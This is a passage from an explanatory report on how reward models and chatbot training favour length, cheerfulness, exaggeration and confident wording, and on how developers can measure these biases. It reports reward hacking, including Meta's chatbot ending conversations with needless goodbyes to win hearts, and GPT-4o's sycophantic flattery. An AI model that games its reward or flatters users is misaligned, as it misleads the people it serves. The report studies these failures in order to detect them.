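Caoui mainly wanted to estimate what users value in a chatbot, much as economists estimate what buyers value in a car. The analysis uses 85,257 Arena contests and lets preferences vary between users and between prompts. Unlike the raw win rates, it also controls for which chatbot wrote each answer.

The effect of tone is much smaller when the answers are otherwise identical. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in Arena's figures. In Caoui's simplest model, a positive answer would beat an otherwise identical neutral one about 54% of the time. In the fuller model, which allows tastes to differ, it would win about 51% of the time for an average user. Caoui's "positive" category is broader than Arena's "very positive" because it includes mildly friendly answers. Still, much of the raw advantage probably comes from other qualities of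 cheerful answers.

An average user values length much more than a positive tone. An answer one standard deviation longer (roughly 1,200 tokens) is worth about as much to that user as 20 extra points on a 100-point index of the chatbot's benchmark performance, while a positive tone is worth less than two points. Caoui cautions that the length figure probably includes a preference for complete answers, because a complete answer to a difficult question needs more words.

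Users' tastes vary a lot around these averages. If tastes follow a normal distribution, as Caoui assumes, the estimates imply that about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter answer to a typical prompt, and about 45% would prefer a neutral answer to a positive one. Arena's users are more technical than the public, so the proportions could be different elsewhere.

Chatbot answers have meanwhile shifted toward the style that Arena voters favor. Between summer 2024 and April to July 2025, the average answer on Arena grew from 563 to 995 tokens, the share with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and the share containing an emoji rose from 2% to 15%. Developers may have been training their models to win votes, but the site was also testing different models by then and receiving a different mix of prompts.

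### Rewards taken from users' reactions

Some developers also train on the reactions of people using the finished product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

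The researchers trained two versions of the chatbot with different weights on the heart score, plus a baseline without it. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

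The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%, because the researchers had made sure the heart score was only weakly correlated with length. This is the clearest evidence here that a reward can produce enthusiasm without verbosity.

The goodbyes were reward hacking. Users tended to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, and in one case it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

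One cheerful reply to a user's thanks was "May you have a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity." This is effusive but makes no factual claim, so it is only indirect evidence of exaggeration. More worryingly for reviews, the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so it could hardly have penalised an unsupported superlative.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

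OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed ChatGPT's system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

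OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the version because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about causes than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI described it as an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. Flattery also overlaps only partly with exaggeration, since a chatbot can endorse an impulsive decision without overstating anything.

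### Is it hacking if people like it?

The case for calling enthusiasm or length a form of reward hacking has three premises:

1. The reward model gives a higher score to text with the feature, even when the content is no better.
2. The feature doesn't serve the reader.
3. Training makes the feature more common because it raises the score.

There is good evidence that many reward models overrate length. Their treatment of enthusiasm varies. FsfairX lowered scores for exclamation marks, while Meta's heart model favoured a warm tone. There is also good evidence that training exploits what the reward favours, including the planted formatting, the goodbyes at Meta and the longer answers that Singhal and colleagues measured. Most disagreement is about whether these features help the reader.

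The obvious objection is that people really do prefer warm and thorough answers. Arena's voters don't know which chatbot they are voting for and have nothing to gain by pretending, so if they choose the longer answer, it seems presumptuous to call that a bias. Caoui estimates that the value users got from chatbots grew by 38% to 54% in the year to July 2025, and attributes about 39% of the average user's gain to better style, which includes tone, formatting and length. Caoui also notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because users missed the older model's style.

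Similarly, Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta's chatbot who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, so hearts may reflect more than momentary pleasure.

A reply to this objection is that a quick vote measures how an answer looks before the reader has used it. Someone can vote for a glowing kettle review within a minute but will only discover the stiff lid after buying the kettle. Conversations on Arena last 1.3 turns on average, so voters rarely have time to find this kind of problem. In its first statement on the rollback, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

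This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. OpenAI published no figures showing that users who liked the update at first came to dislike it. At Meta, helpfulness fell as hearts rose, but the helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on the choices of expert annotators. The link between hearts and users staying doesn't prove the other side right either. People who enjoy chatting may send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot's tone. Han and colleagues do not report whether the more cheerful versions kept more users.

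Longer answers are sometimes better. A first-time kettle owner, for example, may need the extra safety warning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that treating length bias as a spurious correlation explains it poorly, because longer answers often contain more information. It therefore aims only to stop reward models from preferring a wrong answer just because it is wordier, not to make them indifferent to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two ways of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

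Whether enthusiasm or length serves the reader is best judged one passage at a time. Most of the padded kettle review can go, but the safety warning should stay. A buyer may enjoy reading "best kettle ever made" and still be misled by it. There is little reason to fault a cheerful reply to a user's thanks if the user likes it, since it misleads nobody.

Even a genuine preference can lead to a bad result if a developer optimises for it too strongly. Someone who likes a friendly answer may not want the friendliest answer possible, and users differ. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that "a single default can't capture every preference" among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, labellers chose the shorter review in a third of the unclear cases, but a policy trained hard on the resulting score would almost never write a shorter review.

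## Testing a reward model for these biases

A developer can check a reward model for length bias before training a policy against it. In the simplest test, which needs no human labels, a chatbot writes several responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer calculates the correlation between score and length. Averaging this correlation over many prompts gives the within-prompt correlation, which Singhal and colleagues also used.

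Mixing answers to different prompts can give a very different result. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two questions about a kettle:

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lid stiff? | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| How do I descale it? | 110, 120, 130 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

Within each prompt, longer answers score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers, the correlation is +0.95 because the descaling answers are longer and score higher. The within-prompt correlation is more relevant to training because a policy can change how it answers a prompt but not which prompt it gets.

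*One Bias After Another* measured the correlation between length and reward for five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was 0.32 with all the answers pooled and 0.10 within prompts. An earlier method of correcting for length cut the pooled correlation to 0.04 but slightly raised the within-prompt correlation, to 0.12. A developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have thought the correction had worked.

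### What a correlation can't separate

Even a within-prompt correlation between score and length doesn't show whether a reward model favors padding or useful detail. Suppose a reward model scores kettle reviews only by how many correct facts they contain. If four reviews contain one, two, three and four facts, at six words per fact, the correlation is exactly 1. A reward model that counted words would produce the same correlation on those reviews, but only the word-counting model would reward padding.

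A correlation near zero between length and reward can also hide a bias. Long answers often contain more mistakes, so a reward model might deduct points for the mistakes and add about as many for the length. A policy could then raise its score by padding answers that have no mistakes.

Developers can count facts and mistakes separately and include them in a regression, much as Arena did with style. But this adjusts only for the qualities they measure, and counting the facts in thousands of answers is slow. It is usually easier to change the text and see whether the score changes.

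### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a text that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. To test for a preference for superlatives, a developer could take 200 kettle reviews and add superlatives to a copy of each without changing the facts. "It boils a litre in three minutes" might become "It boils a litre in a breathtaking three minutes, the fastest ever."

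Suppose the reward model scores the inflated version higher in 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. If superlatives had no effect on the scores, a result this lopsided would almost never occur. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so 200 pairs made from ten versions each of 20 reviews would provide less evidence.

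The next step is to ask people to choose between the same versions. They need to see the reviewer's notes, because otherwise they can't tell whether the evidence supports "the fastest ever". Suppose the majority prefers the inflated version in 90 pairs:

| | People prefer inflated | People prefer plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers inflated | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| Reward model prefers plain | 15 | 45 | 60 |
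| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The reward model chooses the inflated version 25 percentage points more often than people do, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 33 points. It also disagrees with people on 80 of the 200 pairs, or 40%. Both figures are useful because the totals can match even when the model and people disagree on many pairs. If people had also chosen the inflated version in 140 pairs, the two could still have disagreed on as many as 120.

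As with FsfairX and bold text, these percentages don't show how much the feature adds to the score, so the tester should also record the average difference in score. Raw differences are hard to compare between reward models because each model has its own scale. In *One Bias After Another*, the average score for a preferred answer on one benchmark was 18.1 from one model and 0.4 from another. Dividing each model's difference by its usual spread of scores among answers to one prompt makes the comparison fairer.

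The 200 pairs form an audit set, a fixed collection of texts for testing the reward model. A good result applies only to texts like those in the set. The section on corrections describes a proof that no such set can certify a corrected reward model.

### Rewriting twice

Changing only one feature is difficult. "A breathtaking three minutes, the fastest ever" has more words than "three minutes", so a reward model with a length bias might prefer it for its length. A third version with the same number of extra words, all neutral, would help separate the effect of exaggeration from that of length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) also builds pairs meant to separate verbosity from content quality, but uses them for training.

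The problem gets worse when a language model writes the pairs, as it usually does in large tests. If the tester asks for a more enthusiastic review, the model may also correct the spelling, smooth out the sentences and leave out the stiff lid, and any of these changes could affect the score.

The rewriter's general style can also affect the score. *One Bias After Another* tested this on 4,800 answers by measuring how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that were especially typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. These are only correlations, so the typical answers may also have been better. But if a rewriter writes in a style that the reward model favours, some of the score difference in a simple before-and-after comparison will come from that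 style rather than from the superlatives.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, reduce this error by rewriting twice. The rewriter first adds the feature, then takes the result and removes the feature again. The tester compares the two rewrites and sets the original aside. Here is how this works with invented scores, where the superlatives are worth 0.3 points and the rewriter's polish is worth 0.5:

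| Version | Superlatives | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | No | No | 2.0 |
| Rewritten to add superlatives | Yes | Yes | 2.8 |
| Rewritten again to remove them | No | Yes | 2.5 |

Comparing the inflated version with the original gives a difference of 0.8, which is far too high. Comparing it with the final version gives the correct 0.3, because the rewriter has polished both and the effect of the polish cancels out.

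The error cancels fully only if polish adds the same amount to the score in both rewrites. If the second rewrite adds another 0.1 points for polish, the final version scores 2.6 and the estimate falls to 0.2. The rewriter might also remove too much and leave the review flatter than the original, which would make the estimated effect of superlatives too large. Reading a sample of the pairs and counting the facts in each version should catch the worst cases.

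Reber and colleagues give sentiment as one example of a feature their method can test. To test for exaggeration, a developer would need to tell the rewriter to make the claims stronger while keeping the facts the same.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this method to five features: length, list structure, technical jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote it again to weaken the feature. The queries on length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about language research.

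The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork, and three chatbots acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair. Paid online workers did this for all but the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. The gap for jargon was similar, at 47.5% against 20.9%. For lists, the reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. So a high rate alone doesn't show that a reward model differs from what people want.

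Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For sycophancy the rate was 40.6%, even though the reward models chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did. They often chose that answer in different pairs, as in the kettle example, where the totals are equal but the individual choices differ. The chatbot judges were much more clearly biased toward sycophancy, choosing the agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

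Some of this conflict probably reflects noise in the human votes. The paper measures agreement among the three judges by counting a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds. Agreement on length was 71.9%, whereas three people voting by coin toss would average 75%, or a little less if some of them could also declare a tie. Individual verdicts on length were therefore very unreliable, and even a perfect reward model would have conflicted with many of them.

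The overall preference for shorter answers is more trustworthy. Excluding ties and split votes, people preferred the longer answer in 30 of 89 length pairs (33.7%). A share that far below half would rarely occur by chance, though the 95% interval is still wide, at roughly 24% to 44%.

#### How pure were the pairs?

The researchers told GPT-4o to make each answer longer but "change *nothing* else". One of the paper's own examples shows how hard this is. The short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions jogging, cycling and "cortisol levels". It contains more information and more jargon, so the comparison tests more than padding.

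Rewriting twice cancels changes that both versions share, but the longer version still has facts that the shorter one lacks. If reward models give higher scores for those facts, the 60.1% overstates their preference for padding. People saw the same facts and still mostly chose the shorter answer, so the gap between reward models and people remains informative.

None of the five features is exaggeration. Sycophancy comes closest, but the instructions for making an answer more agreeable included "Make sure to not be over the top." By design, the test therefore excluded the extravagant wording that a test of exaggeration would need.

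#### Tracing the preference to the training data

The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn both preferences from such data, just as a mild preference became a strong rule in the example with 100 kettle reviews.

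They also calculated how strongly each feature predicted the choices in their test pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the reward model's choices, but the difference in sign is more striking, because it means that people were, on average, slightly put off by features the reward model favoured.

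This trace explains jargon and structure better than length. In the training sample, the correlation between length and human choice was about the same as in the test pairs, where people tended to prefer shorter answers, yet the reward models favoured longer ones. Length may have accompanied something else that annotators liked, or the reward models may have got the preference elsewhere, such as from the language models they were built from. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

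### Some reward models prefer short answers

The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured longer answers on average, but some others have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school maths problems from GSM8K, where a correct answer can be long or short. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong solution. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length. This lengthened the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, while the wrong ones averaged 184.

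Each reward model chose between a correct solution and a wrong one. A model with no length bias should have picked the correct solution equally often whether that solution was short or long.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
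| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, an older reward model from 2023, is biased towards longer solutions. It did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was longer probably reflects a preference for length and very little ability in maths. It might well have chosen the longer solution nearly as often if that solution had been wrong.

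The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers selected the training data partly to remove a preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, picked the wrong solution in almost 44% of pairs when the correct one was verbose, compared with 19% when it was concise.

Correlations would mostly not have revealed this. When the researchers pooled answers to many prompts on a separate benchmark, score correlated positively with length for all five models, at 0.27 to 0.61. A developer who relied on those figures might have added a length penalty to a reward model that already penalised length. Within prompts, the correlations on GSM8K were close to zero for the four newer models. The correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B was +0.03, even though it had the largest drop in the controlled test.

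These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The within-prompt test used solutions of whatever length a small model wrote, while the controlled test used solutions made very long on request. Ordinary variation in length could have no effect on a reward model's scores even if the model penalises a 477-word solution to a school maths problem.

The drop in accuracy may have other causes. The rewriter was fairly small and could have introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, and only the verbose solutions went through the extra rewrite. Rewriting them back to their original length would have made the comparison fairer. Including long wrong solutions would also have helped, since a model that dislikes length should reject those more often. Still, poor rewriting doesn't easily explain the contrast with DeBERTa, because all five models scored the same solutions. Developers have to measure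 the direction of the bias for each reward model, preferably on the kind of text that the policy will write.

#### Confident wrong answers

*One Bias After Another* also tested whether reward models prefer confident wording. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others unchanged. For a wrong answer, the hedged version is better because it warns the reader.

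The reward models mostly preferred the flat version. In 19 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets, the flat wrong answer won more often than the hedged wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer also lowered its win rate against a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The hedge adds seven words, but that small difference in length seems unlikely to explain such a large effect.

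Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference for certainty barely depended on whether it could identify the right answer. It preferred the unhedged version of the correct answer 99.8% of the time on general-knowledge questions it ranked correctly, and 98.7% of the time on those it got wrong. These results are evidence about overconfidence and only indirectly about exaggeration. But a reward model that favours certainty even when it can't identify the right answer might also favour "the best kettle ever made", whatever the notes contain.

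### Searching for biases nobody has named

Each of the tests above requires someone to suspect a particular feature, such as superlatives or length, before testing for it. Policies may exploit features that no one would think to check.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose possible biases, described in ordinary language, then refine the proposals over several rounds. The method found both known and new biases. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often mistakenly favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with invented content. Few people would have thought to test for spacing, but the preference for invented content is more worrying for reviews, because a policy could exploit it by making up a customer's experience with a product. They also found evidence that refining the best proposals in an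 evolutionary search works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

#### Adding and removing a behaviour

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) begins with two answers that a reward model has scored differently. A language model, called the explainer, suggests behaviours that might account for the difference. Another model then adds a suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

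Requiring both changes partly protects against the polish problem. In the earlier example, the superlatives added 0.3 points and the polish added 0.5, so adding superlatives would raise a review's score by 0.8, which looks like strong evidence. Removing them from another review would subtract 0.3, but the polish would still add 0.5, so the score would rise by 0.2 and the explanation would fail. The test can therefore miss real biases, but polish alone can't make a false explanation pass.

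He and colleagues used the results to train the explainer to make better suggestions. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o, the figure was 35% to 38%. Most explanations fail, so even one that sounds convincing needs testing.

The researchers examined 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and identified six behaviours that might earn unwarranted reward. Two of them closely match the subjects of this report. "Verbosity padding" expands the same content without adding much value, and "assertive decisiveness" uses stronger wording than the substance warrants. The second is almost the definition of exaggeration, so this is one of the few direct hints that a reward model might favour it.

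The evidence is thin, though. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and the paper's example of assertive decisiveness only changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", which is much milder than "best ever made". According to the paper's broader summary of its preferences, the same reward model also favoured plain, direct answers with little embellishment. Both findings could be true of different prompts, and neither shows which preference would be stronger in a kettle review. Testing that would require a set of counterfactual pairs like the 200 described earlier.

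#### Patterns a program can check

A description such as "assertive wording" leaves room for interpretation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write each suggested pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, a line might check whether a review contains both "best" and "ever". A program then runs every pattern over the dataset and tests whether texts with the pattern are more likely to have a particular label.

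Testing many patterns produces false alarms. If a developer tests 1,000 useless patterns at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear significant by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava adjust the threshold to account for this, then require each pattern to hold up on data they set aside at the start.

A model may not rely on a pattern that appears in the data, so the last check is to edit the pattern out of a text and see whether the prediction changes. For two classifiers trained on the same set of logical-inference questions, this check confirmed that one relied on nine of ten patterns and the other on six. It found none that the classifier relied on in a sentiment task.

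Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, but ran only the discovery and statistical stages. They found patterns that separated preferred from rejected answers. Because they did not run the editing stage, these patterns describe only the benchmark, and a reward model may or may not have learned them.

#### Scoring every one-token reply

A tester can also search without any suggestions by choosing a prompt, treating every token in the vocabulary as a complete reply, and ranking the replies by score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses this exhaustive search and provides public code for it. Researchers who ran such searches have found large differences between reward models trained for similar purposes. They have also found that rankings depend heavily on how the prompt is worded and that reward models overvalue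 common tokens.

Because "best" and "great" are very common words, a reward model's bonus for common tokens might favour them even if labellers had no special liking for praise. The bonus would also favour "good" and "fine", so a developer would need to compare strong and mild words that are about equally common.

A high score for "perfect" in a kettle review doesn't prove a bias towards exaggeration, since the kettle might deserve it. The tester could write two prompts asking for a one-word verdict, one with notes describing fifteen years of faultless use and the other with notes about a stiff lid. If the reward model scores "perfect" above "decent" by the same margin both times, its scores don't reflect the evidence in the notes.

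Exhaustive search is practical only for very short replies. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token replies, so a tester won't find even "best ever" without already suspecting it. Searching one-token replies also can't reveal a bias toward padding, and a word that scores well alone may not raise the score of a full review.

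## Finding exaggeration and padding in the trained chatbot

A biased reward model may not produce a biased chatbot. *One Bias After Another* found preferences about length and confidence in all five reward models it tested, but it did not examine whether policies learn them in training. It notes that the starting policy, the algorithm and the sampling method may also affect what a policy learns. A developer therefore has to measure exaggeration and padding in the trained chatbot's own responses.

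### Why a bias may not carry over

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much optimisation changes the share of completions that have some feature. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but the result holds for any feature that a text either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference model's completions that have the feature. The average of exp(score/β) is m₁ for completions with the feature, m₀ for those without it, and Z for all of them. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) In the earlier kettle example with β = 1, the gushing review C had p = 0.01, m₁ = 90.0, m₀ = 6.8 and Z = 7.6. The formula gives a rise of 10.8 percentage points, from 1% to 11.8%, which matches the table.

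Under weak optimisation, the change in how often a feature appears is roughly p(1 − p) times the gap in average score, divided by β. If superlative reviews score 0.3 points more on average and β = 1, the share of reviews with superlatives will rise by about 7.5 percentage points for a policy that used them in half its reviews, but by only 0.03 percentage points for one that used them in one review in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a feature almost not at all when the model hardly varies in it. As review C showed, that is safe to assume only while optimisation stays weak.

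The gap in the formula also differs from the one that counterfactual pairs measure. Adding superlatives to a review might raise its score by 0.3 points, but if the policy's reviews with superlatives usually leave out a fact worth a full point, they score lower than its plain ones. Training then makes superlatives rarer, at least until the policy learns to write reviews that include both the superlatives and the fact.

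Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every superlative review scores 1, while plain reviews score 0 except for one in a hundred, which is unusually informative and scores 5. Superlative reviews have the higher average (1 against 0.05), so weak optimisation makes them more common. Below a β of about 0.96, the rare informative reviews account for most of m₀, and superlatives become less common than at the start. Shapira and colleagues use the same construction to show that a gap in average score predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation.

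A policy can also learn behaviours that the reward model doesn't favour, such as the longer wrong answers that GRPO may encourage. Testing the reward model can't reveal these.

### A log for the review-writer

Before training, the developer of a review-writing chatbot could set aside 200 prompts with notes, plus some requests unrelated to reviews. Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) would answer all of them under the same sampling settings. A program would record the average score, the KL divergence, the length, the number of superlatives per 100 words, and the share of repeated content according to one of the redundancy measures described earlier.

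People then rate the reviews from 1 to 7 with the notes in front of them. They see reviews from all the checkpoints in random order and don't know which checkpoint wrote which, so they can't favour the later ones out of optimism. Here is an invented log for the 200 review prompts:

| Step | KL divergence | Score | Words | Superlatives per 100 words | Repeated content | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
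| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.5 | 3% | 4.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.7 | 52 | 0.6 | 3% | 4.9 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.7 | 46 | 1.5 | 3% | 4.9 |
| 600 | 8 | 2.3 | 50 | 4.0 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 800 | 14 | 2.9 | 97 | 4.1 | 18% | 3.9 |

By step 200, the reviews are 12 words longer but no more repetitive, and readers like them better. A developer who treated all growth in length as padding would mistake this improvement for a flaw.

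Between steps 200 and 400, the rate of superlatives more than doubles, while the score and the ratings stay the same. The increase deserves attention even though it looks like only a change of style, because later training now has more superlatives to reinforce.

The next 200 steps look like reward hacking. The score rises by 0.6 and superlatives become far more common, but the ratings don't improve. The developer can check the cause by deleting the superlatives from the step-600 reviews and scoring them again. If most of the 0.6 disappears, the superlatives caused most of the increase.

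By step 800 the policy is overoptimised. The score is still rising, but the reviews are almost twice as long and much more repetitive, and readers rate them lower than the reviews from before training. The number of superlatives per review has doubled from two to four, but the superlative rate barely changes because padding dilutes it. The rate alone is therefore misleading, so it makes sense to log both figures.

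If ratings of single reviews have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.12. The drop of 0.9 at the end is therefore far too large to be noise, but the dip of 0.1 at step 600 could easily be.

KL divergence rises in every row, including the one where the reviews improve the most, so it doesn't measure quality. It is mainly useful for comparing runs. If policies trained with two different reward models end up the same distance from the reference model, but only one writes exaggerated reviews, the difference in reward models is the more likely cause.

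### Length-controlled win rates

Human ratings at every checkpoint are expensive, so developers often use a strong chatbot as a judge to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge is biased toward long answers, padding will raise the win rate even when the answers are no better.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the best-known correction. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions, on which a version of GPT-4 Turbo served as both baseline and judge. The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

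P(policy wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + d)))

The term q is the difference in strength between the policy and the baseline, and d adjusts for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. In the middle term, Δ is the length of the policy's response minus the length of the baseline's response to the same instruction, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length counts for less.

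After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. This average estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a developer compares a trained review-writer with the supervised model on 400 prompts. On half of them, the two reviews are equally long and the trained model wins 52% of the time. On the other half, the trained model's reviews are much longer and it wins 72% of the time. Its raw win rate is 62%, 12 points above an even split. If the two halves are equally difficult, the regression attributes the extra wins in the second half to length, and the length-controlled win rate is 52%. With 400 prompts, a two-point lead is too small to distinguish from a tie.

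The calculation works because the difference in length varies between prompts. If every trained review were exactly 40 words longer than the review it was compared with, a regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's. After correction for length, the win rates were 30.0% for the Mistral model and 40.4% for Claude. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through preference training, which fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

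They also asked models to be brief or detailed. The baseline's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. With length control, these rates became 41.9% and 51.6%. Length control therefore removes most, but not all, of the benefit of asking for longer answers.

Correcting for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, across 38 models. This suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured long answers even more than Arena's voters did. The corrected figure may still have some length bias, because the voters favour long answers too.

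A developer could try to exploit the length correction by cutting bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute their losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how large φ can become reduced it to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%.

#### What the correction leaves out

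Length control removes credit for all extra length, whether it is padding or useful detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. It finds that length affects verdicts through the second part. If so, length control will sometimes penalise a policy for producing more informative answers.

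The correction also does not adjust for exaggeration. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features to the regression, much as Arena does with its style controls. A developer could add superlatives per 100 words, but the adjusted figure would still not show whether the kettle's notes supported those superlatives.

#### Length control in 2026

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by length-controlled win rate, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). The paper rechecked published claims with two simpler adjustments, one of which keeps only the prompts where the answers differ in length by at most 25%. In at least one case the models' order depended on the judge and the adjustment used, so a narrow length-controlled lead is weak evidence.

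Arena-Hard-v2, another automatic benchmark, has a built-in length control. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), one policy's score on hard prompts fell from 20.40 to 17.30 when the researchers applied this control to the same answers and verdicts. That left it 0.37 points ahead of the closest of its three rivals, which scored 16.93 after control.

Correcting for length matters less when the task itself limits length. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) found that raw and length-controlled win rates were within one or two points of each other, perhaps because a source text leaves a translator little room for padding. It reports that a stable figure requires about 400 comparisons.

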